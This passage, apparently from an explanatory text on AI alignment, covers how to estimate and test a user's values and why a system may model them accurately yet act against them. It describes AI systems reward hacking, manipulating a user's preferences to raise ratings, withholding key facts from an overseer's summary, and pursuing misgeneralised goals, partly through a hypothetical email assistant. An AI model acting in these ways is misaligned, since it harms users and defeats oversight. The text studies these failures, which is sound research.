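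The delivery example showed that someone's choices don't fix the scale of their rewards, but the Nash product also has the advantage of ranking options the same way whatever that scale is. If the second person's points were doubled, to 2 and 10, adding would switch to favouring the second option, 14 to 11, while multiplying would still favour it, 40 to 18. However, the Nash product needs a zero point for each person, such as what they would get if they reached no agreement, and comparisons between options don't supply that either.

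Developers can sometimes avoid a single compromise by grouping users. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who sorted train travellers by their priorities, allow anything from one group for everyone to one group per person. More groups can represent individuals better but may be hard to tell apart, so developers have to balance the two. In the privacy example, an assistant could use 0.9 for two people and 0.1 for the third when it handles their separate calendars. If they share one calendar and must decide whether to upload it, they still need a rule for settling the disagreement.

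## Checking the estimate against the person

Developers can test their estimate of a user's preferences by comparing its predictions with what that person chooses, whether they build a separate model for each user or sort users into groups. A high score is easy to get if the test cases resemble the training data, or if almost everyone would answer them the same way.

### Choosing the test cases

Suppose the developers of the thesis supervisor's assistant have 300 of her decisions about extensions. They could build the model from 240 of them and count how many of the other 60 it predicts, but choosing the 60 at random would make the test too easy. If a student wrote three times about the same broken laptop, two of the emails may end up in the training data and the third in the test, so the model can predict her decision on the third by copying her decisions on the other two.

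The developers should check whether the model works in new situations by setting aside a whole kind of case for testing, such as every request about group work. They should check whether it stays accurate over time by training it on her decisions up to December and testing it on those from January onwards. A model that passes a test on randomly chosen decisions but fails on group work has probably learned how she handles familiar requests but not her reasons for handling them that way.

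### Comparing with a model that doesn't know the person

If the supervisor refuses 85% of requests, a program that always refuses will match about 51 of her 60 decisions. A model that matches 54 is only three decisions better. Developers should therefore compare their model with a prediction for the average supervisor, and with the same model given no information about her.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A *digital twin* is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. The researchers gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a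 fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

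The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Using people's earlier answers did not significantly improve accuracy over using demographic facts. It did help the twins distinguish between people, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197.

An average can also hide large errors for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. For openness, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large reference population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Half of these users scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that rates everyone as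 open will do well on average. Another model, Gemma, had a slightly lower average error without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49).

These models are old, and personality traits are not values, so the figures are a poor guide to what current assistants can do. The breakdown is still worth copying because a user with unusual priorities has the most to gain from a personal model.

### What a few answers per user add

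In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short questionnaire improves predictions about a particular person. They had 1,079 people in the US each rate how strongly 30 posts from the social network X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. People often disagreed. For example, everyone saw concern for others in a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible, but only some also saw humility.

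The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely two sets of ratings agreed on the order of the 19 values for the same post. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
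| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model plus 25 answers from that person | 0.334 |

The correlations are low partly because many posts express few values. If two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

To choose the 25 questions, the researchers asked another 51 people to rate the same 30 posts and looked for the combinations of post and value that best captured how those people differed. The final model agreed with a person 66% more than other people did, but most of that improvement came from training on shared judgements. The 25 answers raised the correlation by about 14%, from 0.294 to 0.334.

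This is a useful gain for a few minutes of someone's time, but it might be smaller for a new user. The researchers tested the model on new posts, not new people, so the training data could include the same person's ratings of other posts. They also measured which values people see in posts, not which values they hold. The two are related, since for 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. An assistant that passed this test would still need a separate test of whether it can identify its user's own priorities.

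### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

Two people may show low agreement because they really differ, or because neither would give the same answer twice. If people are inconsistent, no model can predict them perfectly.

Suppose the supervisor decides on the same set of requests twice, a few weeks apart, and gives the same answer 85% of the time. Assume that she has a settled view of each request, and that each answer departs from it with the same probability e, independently of the others. She repeats herself when both answers follow her settled view or both depart from it, so

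(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85.

This gives an e of about 0.08. A model that always predicted her settled view of a request would therefore match only about 92% of her individual answers, compared with 85% for copying her earlier answers.

With that repeat rate, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 92% at best. Suppose she is certain about 70% of the requests and tosses a coin for the other 30%. She still repeats 85% of her answers (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), but nobody can expect to predict more than 85% of them. If she remembers her first answers, she may also repeat her slips and look more consistent than she is. A model could exceed the ceiling if it had information about what caused her slips, such as tiredness, but it would be predicting her mistakes as well as her views.

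Researchers who study recommender systems call this limit the *magic barrier*. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) shows how to calculate it for several measures of accuracy. A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, bases its ceiling on how often one of five raters agrees with the majority of the other four. It treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect and most likely the result of test answers leaking into the training data. This ceiling applies to predicting a panel's preferences, so a model of one person needs a ceiling based on that person's repeated answers.

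Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected such answers in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people and had it predict that person's answers to a long-running US social survey. The model got 68.85% right, while the participants themselves repeated 81.25% of their answers two weeks later. The researchers divide the first figure by the second to get a score of 0.85. When the model had only demographic facts, the score was 0.71, so personal information helped much more here than in the study by Peng and colleagues. This may be because interviews reveal more than questionnaires, or because the interviews covered some of the same themes as the survey. The score can exceed 1, since a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them.

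The ceiling on accuracy can be low even for simple choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If people were equally likely to slip in every comparison, 73.9% would put the ceiling at about 85%. The paper's model predicted 72.8% of these strong preferences, which is about 12 points below that ceiling, compared with 27 points below a perfect score. This ceiling is a rough estimate because it rests on 46 comparisons and people could also call the replies about the same.

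### How stable moral judgements are

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) studied more serious choices. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

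They defined *stability* as how often a person gave their own most frequent answer to a repeated pair. This is higher than the repeat rate. For example, someone with 86% stability would give the same answer on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

In the second study, stability was above 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone chose the same patient, and between 86% and 88% for three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over the controversial pairs when they departed from their usual answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority, as the logistic choice model predicts. Unfortunately, these close cases also reveal the most about how someone weighs one feature against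 another.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each session. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Sixty answers are not many to learn from, and even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules, the models agreed only 89% of the time. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore doesn't show that a person's preferences change between sessions almost as much as they differ from a stranger's.

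### Moral change or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

The researchers grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how well models from successive sessions agreed. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because people whose choices are hard to model will tend to have both less agreement between sessions and less accurate predictions.

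Errors in the unstable group also grew as the test choices got further from the training data, for three of the four training sessions. A test on random answers from the same session would have missed this, which is a good reason to hold out answers from later dates for testing.

Even the more stable participants relied on fewer of the patients' eight features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or got tired of reading eight facts about each patient. An assistant should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce exactly the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices.

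*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation that show how people's reasons can help explain their choices. One participant noticed that they were weighing how much a patient could work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to indicate quality of life. This might look like inconsistency in a record of choices alone, but the explanation suggests that the participant had reconsidered.

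In these studies, laypeople answered questions about hypothetical patients over days or weeks, so the results can't show how doctors' views develop over years. In the larger study, only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Combining many people's answers does not always cancel out the noise in them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, so developers should check for a stable preference before personalising anything. Repeating a few questions is an easy way to start. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), for example, shows every participant the same 20 scenarios twice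 and weights their answers by consistency when combining them across people.

### Checking the system's confidence

An assistant that can predict when it is likely to be wrong can leave those decisions to its user. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 50 decisions, it should be right about 45 times. If it is right only 35 times, it is overconfident and will send refusals when it should have asked the user. Developers can check this by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing the stated confidence with the share that were correct. They should repeat the check for new situations and later dates, since confidence that is justified for familiar requests may not be justified elsewhere.

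*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a related check, which measures accuracy on the quarter, half and three-quarters of comparisons where the model's scores for the two replies differ most. This shows whether the model is right more often when it is more confident, but not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time when it says 99%, and 70% of the time when it says 90%, would do well on this check despite being overconfident in both cases.

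Human inconsistency also limits how confident an assistant should be. If the supervisor departs from her settled view in 20% of close cases, an assistant that understands her perfectly should still be only 80% sure what she will say in such a case. If it is 99% sure, it may have set the rationality parameter β too high.

### Letting the person inspect and contest the result

The supervisor can notice errors that a prediction score would not show. She would see that care for students is missing from her list of values, and she could say whether an unusual decision reflected a change of mind or a bad afternoon. She could also correct a misunderstanding that repeated questions would never expose. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The rater's answers are consistent, but developers who meant "emotionally supportive" will misinterpret them.

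To check the estimate, a user needs to see each value with the decisions that support it and an example of what the assistant would do because of it. She can then dispute the value, the interpretation of her decisions, or what the assistant concludes from it. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 12 researchers who use language models in their work. Participants proposed maps and sliders for understanding and adjusting a model's behaviour. They also regarded not using the model as a way to respond when it didn't fit their values. Developers who count only corrections would mistake the silence of users who respond this way for approval.

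Approval is weak evidence on its own, because people may accept a profile that is flattering or merely plausible. Most supervisors would be pleased to read "You care about fairness, but you know when to make an exception", so their approval would tell the assistant almost nothing. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such descriptions as personally accurate the *Barnum effect*. In the study of the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, participants gave some credit even to answers based on random values, which hints at the same problem.

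A better test is to show the supervisor her own profile alongside another user's and one for the average user, all unlabelled and equally flattering. If she can't tell which is hers, her approval is little evidence that the profile is accurate. If she corrects her profile, developers can check whether the new version predicts her later decisions better than the old one.

If a user's description of her values predicts her decisions less accurately than the estimate does, she may have described the person she would like to be, or her decisions during exam season may fall short of her values. The developers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they should ask her which of the conflicting decisions she stands by.

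People may not like how a system uses their profile, even when they helped write it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants built editable profiles from their own ChatGPT histories. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions to use the profile where relevant, participants preferred the reply that drew on it in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply that didn't in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the chatbot to use the profile wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

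### What passing every check establishes

Suppose the supervisor's assistant passes all these checks. It predicts her decisions almost as well as her consistency allows, including on new kinds of request and in later months, and clearly beats a model of the average supervisor. Its stated confidence roughly matches its accuracy, and she recognises her profile and finds nothing to correct. Its developers then have a good predictor of her judgements in the kinds of situation they sampled. If those were all requests for extensions, they don't know how well it would predict her response to plagiarism. They have also tested only its predictions. An assistant that correctly predicts she would grant a request could still send a refusal, and only tests of its behaviour would reveal that.

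## Why a system can model values accurately and still not act on them

An assistant whose estimate of its user's values has passed every check can still treat the user badly. The estimate may have no influence on what the assistant does, or it may contain a rare error that makes a bad action look like the best one, so the assistant chooses it. Training may have given the assistant a narrower aim than its developers intended. The user's values may also change, sometimes because of the assistant. A better model of the user's values helps with some of these failures, but it can make the last one worse.

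### When the estimate does not control the action

Suppose the thesis supervisor's assistant has two parts. One predicts her decisions, and the other writes and sends her replies. The developers trained the second part to clear her inbox quickly, and refusing an extension usually ends a correspondence sooner than granting one. When a student asks for an extension because of a family emergency, the first part puts the probability that she would grant it at 95%, but the second part sends a refusal. Raising the 95% to 99% would not change the reply, because the second part does not use the prediction. The developers would have to connect the two parts, for example by blocking any reply that the first part predicts she would reject.

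The division is harder to see in a language model, because the same network answers questions about values and chooses what to do. Researchers therefore disagree about how much its good answers show. On one side, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that a highly intelligent machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared such a machine to a genie that knows but doesn't care. "Care" here refers to the objective that guides a system's actions, and need not involve feelings.

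*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Bensinger's argument that programmers have to write a system's first objective before they fully understand human values, and that the system will still act on that objective even if it later understands those values better than they do. In Bensinger's argument, adding an instruction to adopt the right values later would not solve this, because the programmers would have to express "the right values" correctly in that instruction. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares such a system to people, who do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

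Barnett accepts that understanding values is different from caring about them. His point is about *value specification*, an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so people couldn't rely on it to judge outcomes. He argues that GPT-4 openly tells people which outcomes are good and bad, almost as reliably as an average person would. It also generally does what people mean when they give it instructions.

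Barnett thinks MIRI expected it to be hard to get a machine to identify human values. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building, but the wish leaves out much of what he wants, such as her arriving unharmed. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. He concludes that one of two hard problems has turned out to be easier than MIRI thought, and that MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

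In the discussion below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because developers have to instil all of those values in the system's preferences, and a complicated target is harder to instil than a simple one. Soares denied that ordinary people can directly identify a goal in a form that is safe to give to a superintelligent optimiser. By his standard, GPT-4 could match human judgement on everyday dilemmas and still not supply such a goal.

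Another commenter argued that the objective a system learns in training depends on how simple the intended objective is compared with the unintended ones, given what the system already understands about the world. A system that understands the supervisor well can represent "what she will approve if she doesn't look closely" just as easily as "what she values", so training might favour either.

Barnett's side also reasonably asked how the critics know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One participant, who shares MIRI's view of the problem, answered that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. Robust caring would mean having no competing aims, generalising correctly, and holding up when the system optimises much harder. This participant would become more optimistic if developers could make language models impossible to *jailbreak*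 (trick into ignoring their restrictions) without adding filters, which is a condition people can test.

A further objection is that consulting GPT-4 is like dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is easy to program but which nobody thinks solves alignment. The comparison undersells language models, since a program can consult one before every action and give it the full context, which a stranger on the phone would not tolerate. But the comparison is fair in that advice from either source changes what a system does only if something makes the system follow it.

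The implications for people building assistants matter more than whether MIRI has changed its story, and Barnett himself says that current arguments matter far more than ten-year-old ones. Both sides have a point. Developers can consult a function to check the supervisor's outgoing emails against her likely judgement, which would have been very difficult with hand-written rules. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so this part of Barnett's case is stronger now. But a system's ability to answer questions about values doesn't show what guides its behaviour when it isn't being asked about them.

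### What models say and what they choose

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured how often language models' choices match the values they state. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. They paired each scenario with 56 of Schwartz's values, which gave 7,392 pairs. A language model wrote two actions for each pair, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

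Each model then did two separate tasks. In one, it stated how much it agreed with the value in that scenario, and in the other, it chose between the two actions. The researchers asked every question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

| Model | Agreed with the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in favour | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.25% |
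| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 14.96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.48% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.22% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. The direction of the mismatches differed a lot between models. In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in words and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches were mostly the opposite.

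Shen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores measure only how well the models' rejections in the two tasks coincide. The models accepted most values, so rejections were rare and a few mismatches lowered the scores considerably, even with mismatch rates below 20%. The researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

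Some mismatches may come from how the test labels actions. In one scenario about work in India, a model rejected the value of social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The test counts this as seeking power, though many managers who dislike dominating people do all three. When 27 annotators checked a sample of 90 actions, they rated 88% as correct, so mislabelled actions could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. One of the researchers also checked about 7,100 mismatches for possible harm and put 480 in a risk category, most often discrimination.

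The "actions" in this study are still answers to multiple-choice questions, and the values are ones the models state as their own, not estimates of a user's. The study therefore doesn't measure how often assistants would act against their users. It does show that developers can't rely on a model's statements about values instead of observing its choices, even when both are just text. Hegemann and colleagues found a related distinction in their questionnaire, where users' ratings of whether a system understands their values formed a separate factor from their ratings of whether its actions reflect those values.

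### When optimisation finds the errors

Connecting the estimate to the assistant's actions removes the first failure, but optimising the estimate too hard may cause another. In the same discussion, Barnett said that a good specification of values would give developers a good reward model, but that optimising a specification of only human quality to the extreme might produce "weird bugs".

A system can have a low average error and still choose the worst option. Suppose it scores 99 of 100 options correctly, at values between 0 and 1. The last option is worth −10, but the system scores it 2. The error on that option is 12, so the average error over all 100 is only 0.12. The system still picks that option because it has the highest score. If the best option is worth 1, the system's regret is 1 − (−10) = 11.

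A model's average error counts all options equally, but a search for the highest-scoring option favours those with inflated scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on people's preferences, describes this as a change of distribution. Developers test the reward model on one collection of prompts and replies, then train a policy that produces a different collection, so accurate predictions in testing do not guarantee good behaviour from the policy. Chatbots trained this way can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated replies that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The robot that moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o also show learned signals that stopped matching what people wanted once training optimised for them.

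*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) first shows that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every option. In the example, the system can prefer the bad option to the best one only if its errors on the two add up to at least 11, the difference between their true values. With 100 equally common options, the average error would then be at least 0.11, so any lower average would rule out this mistake.

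The second result is that any average error above zero, however small, still allows high regret for some realistic collections of test data. Suppose the bad option makes up only one in 10,000 test cases. The average error falls to 0.0012, and the system still picks the bad option. With a million equally common options, developers would need an average error below 0.000011 to rule out the bad choice, and a personal assistant that writes emails has far more than a million possible replies.

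These worst-case results show what a low error doesn't guarantee, but they don't measure how often things go wrong. But the guarantee is harder to obtain when there are many bad options. With 1,000 distinct ways to write a disastrous email, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of any test set, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%.

Developers usually limit the damage by penalising a policy for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under a standard version of this penalty, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

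its original probability × e^(score / T),

where a larger T means a stronger penalty and weaker optimisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses learning under this kind of weighting, and judges reward models by the true reward that the resulting policy earns instead of their prediction error. The table applies the formula to the 100 options, assuming that the system originally chose at random and that the 99 correct scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

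| Optimisation | Chance of picking the bad option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.40 |
| Weak (T = 1) | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| Strong (T = 0.1) | More than 99.9% | −10.0 |

The penalty makes the failure much less severe, but in this example even weak optimisation does worse than choosing at random. Fluri and colleagues likewise found that regret can remain high despite such penalties. A penalty works best when the original behaviour almost never includes the dangerous options, which is hard to confirm for options nobody has thought of.

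### When a means looks like an end

A reward model can also predict people's judgements perfectly and still be dangerous to optimise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a system with three states. In an invented example of such a system, a robot is at home, in a bakery queue or collecting bread. Each minute at home is worth 0 to its user, each minute in the queue −1, and the minute spent collecting bread 10. The queue has room only one minute in ten, so an average trip takes ten minutes at home, one in the queue and one collecting bread. This earns 9 points in 12 minutes, or 0.75 per minute.

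If the developers ask the user to compare these situations, she will probably say that being in the queue is better than being at home, because bread comes next. Her answers reflect where each situation leads as well as what it is worth in itself. A reward model fitted to such answers would score home at 0, the queue at 7.5 and the bread at 9.25. A robot that maximises these scores would stay in the queue, because it collects 7.5 points a minute there and would average only 1.4 by fetching bread. The user would lose a point every minute and never get any bread.

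A better value model would fix this problem. The developers could ask the user whether she would care about the queue if there were no bread at the end of it, or have her compare whole trips instead of single moments. But the reward model already predicted her original answers perfectly, so its accuracy would give them no reason to do either.

### Repairing the reward where it matters

Because optimisation steers the system towards options it has overrated, developers can use it to find those errors. In the example with 100 options, they could ask the user to compare the system's favourite with an ordinary option. One answer would reveal that the score of 2 is too high for the favourite, which is actually worth −10. If they showed her options at random, they would need 100 attempts on average to find it.

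*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) develops a method along these lines. It starts from an imperfect reward function and corrects it with feedback, comparing the policy that does best under the current function with a reference policy. The paper proves limits on the method's total regret during learning. These match the limits for an earlier method up to constant factors, whether the system knows the consequences of its actions or has to learn them. The firefighter simulation described earlier also supports this approach, since its policies did well only when the system kept asking about its own current behaviour.

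Improving the value model can therefore fix this kind of failure, provided the improvements cover the options the system is moving toward. After each correction, the system may move toward another option that the model scores too highly, so the developers have to repeat the check after every round of training. The method also relies on the user to recognise a bad option. If the supervisor approves a refusal because the assistant left the student's emergency out of its summary, her answer will confirm the error.

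### When training instils something narrower

Even a correct reward function doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue. Training rewards behaviour in particular situations, and several aims may produce the same behaviour there. If the system learns an aim its developers didn't intend, it may behave perfectly until the situation changes. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skills, and the reward function was correct because it had always rewarded the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022) described a similar case in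 which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner even though it was losing points.

The supervisor's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose every training case in which she granted an extension mentioned a hospital. The assistant might learn to grant requests that mention hospitals, and then refuse a student whose flat has burned down, even if its separate estimate of her values correctly predicted that she would grant the extension. A better estimate would help the developers choose a training case that distinguishes acting on her values from granting requests that mention hospitals, such as a fire with no hospital or a routine hospital visit with plenty of notice. But they couldn't tell from the estimate which aim the assistant had already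 learned.

Those early agents were small and played simple games. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers want Claude to behave well beyond the cases they train it on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments that tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to that kind of case.

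Other training carried over much further. Teaching a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is different from being in the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. So training can narrow the gap between knowing what is right and doing it, even when it seems only to improve a model's judgement about other people's problems.

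That is good evidence against the strongest form of pessimism, but it doesn't show that such training works in general. A model that scores near zero on one test might still act differently in a situation unlike any the researchers tried. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

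The two accounts are compatible, because some training transfers and much of it doesn't. Developers can't tell whether their training will transfer from a good score on cases like the training data alone. This suggests training the supervisor's assistant on her reasons for helping students in trouble as well as on her past replies, then testing it on kinds of trouble that appear in neither. Her reasons would come from a better value model, so work on identification could improve behaviour directly here.

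### When the system changes the values

In the failures described so far, the user's values stayed the same. But values can change, and McKinlay and colleagues note that the actions of autonomous agents may shape how human values develop. Keeping the estimate up to date, which was difficult for the models in HorizonBench, accounts for changes that would happen without the system, but doesn't address a system that benefits from causing changes.

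*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the system does. It shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

An imaginary news assistant chooses what its user reads for ten days. At first, she rates calm reporting 6 and angry commentary 2. Three days of angry commentary would change her ratings to 1 for calm reporting and 9 for angry commentary. Ten days of calm reporting would earn 10 × 6 = 60 points. Ten days of angry commentary would earn 3 × 2 = 6 points before the change and 7 × 9 = 63 after it, for a total of 69.

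| Plan | Her ratings at the time | Judged by her original tastes | Judged by her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm reporting | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Angry commentary | 69 | 20 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises her ratings over the ten days will choose angry commentary. It doesn't need to intend to manipulate her, or even to model her tastes. If its developers train it by trial and error over many ten-day periods, it will learn to start with articles she dislikes, because doing so leads to higher ratings later.

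A more accurate value model can make this worse. An assistant that plans ahead but assumes her tastes are fixed would expect only 20 points from angry commentary, so it would choose calm reporting. If the developers improve the model so that it correctly predicts how her tastes respond, the assistant can work out that changing them would gain it 9 points. Its predictions of her ratings would then be right every day, so they would pass any test that compared them with what she said.

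One remedy is to shorten the system's planning horizon. Over six days, angry commentary scores 33 points and calm reporting 36, so an assistant that plans only six days ahead would leave her tastes alone. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can help, but only partly. Some influence raises the score quickly, and an assistant with a short horizon also misses benefits that the user would welcome but that take longer to appear.

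The same ratings could come from a music assistant that introduces its user to opera, which she finds tedious for three days and then loves. Many people would welcome this change but object to the one caused by the angry commentary. A rule based only on ratings has to treat the two cases alike. Judging both plans by her original tastes protects her from the commentary but also keeps her from discovering opera. Judging by her changed tastes allows both. Requiring a plan to be better by both standards blocks both, because opera also loses by her original tastes.

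Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. All of them either allowed some undesirable influence or were too cautious to be useful. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that choosing a different definition won't solve the problem. Even with accurate estimates of a person's past, present and possible future views, developers have to decide which of those views should count.

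The developers of the news assistant could at least ask the user about a change in her tastes before it happens. She might well refuse a week of angry commentary if told it would probably leave her bored by calm reporting, but she might agree to a few dull evenings of opera in order to come to enjoy it. Her answers would be preferences about her own future preferences, which daily ratings don't record. They would protect her only if the assistant followed them even on days when ignoring them would earn a higher rating.

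## Testing whether the system's behaviour is aligned

Even with an accurate estimate of the supervisor's values, her assistant's developers have to watch it act to find out whether it does what it should. They could give it a copy of her inbox, with the same student records, calendar and sending tools, and let it handle requests without any reply reaching a student. They would check everything it did, including whom it copied in and whether it told her what it had done, because an assistant can grant an extension and still forward the student's medical details to the whole department.

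The supervisor should decide each case before she sees the assistant's reply, since a fluent refusal might persuade her. She should also read the student's own message, in case the assistant's summary leaves out the emergency.

To check the result, an independent auditor needs the version of the assistant, the full input, a log of the assistant's actions, the supervisor's own decisions and a record of how the developers chose the cases. If the developers ran 1,000 cases and handed over only the 300 that went well, the auditor couldn't tell from the replies alone that any were missing. The auditor also needs cases that the developers haven't used in training. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training a model on cases like those in the test raised its score but didn't improve its results in separate audits.

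### Turning priorities into test questions

Nobody can test every situation, so the choice of cases matters. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out how few questions could be enough. They compare the resulting test to a driving test, because a person could design it once and give it to any agent.

They call a policy π *ε-aligned* if, in every state s,

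V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε.

V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn from that state under the person's reward function, and V^π(s) is what the agent's policy is expected to earn. The difference is the agent's regret, so ε is the most regret the person will tolerate. When ε is 0, the policy is exactly aligned.

The supervisor's assistant can illustrate the method. The example keeps the earlier weights of 0.6 on care and 0.4 on consistency, along with the earlier scores for an emergency and a mild cold, and assumes that the only other kind of request concerns a broken laptop. Each pair of scores lists care first and consistency second, and the assistant's own weights on them are c and k.

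| Request | Grant | Refuse | Her choice | The assistant agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 8, 2 | 1, 9 | Grant | c > k |
| Broken laptop | 4, 2 | 1, 9 | Refuse | 3c < 7k |
| Mild cold | 2, 2 | 1, 9 | Refuse | c < 7k |

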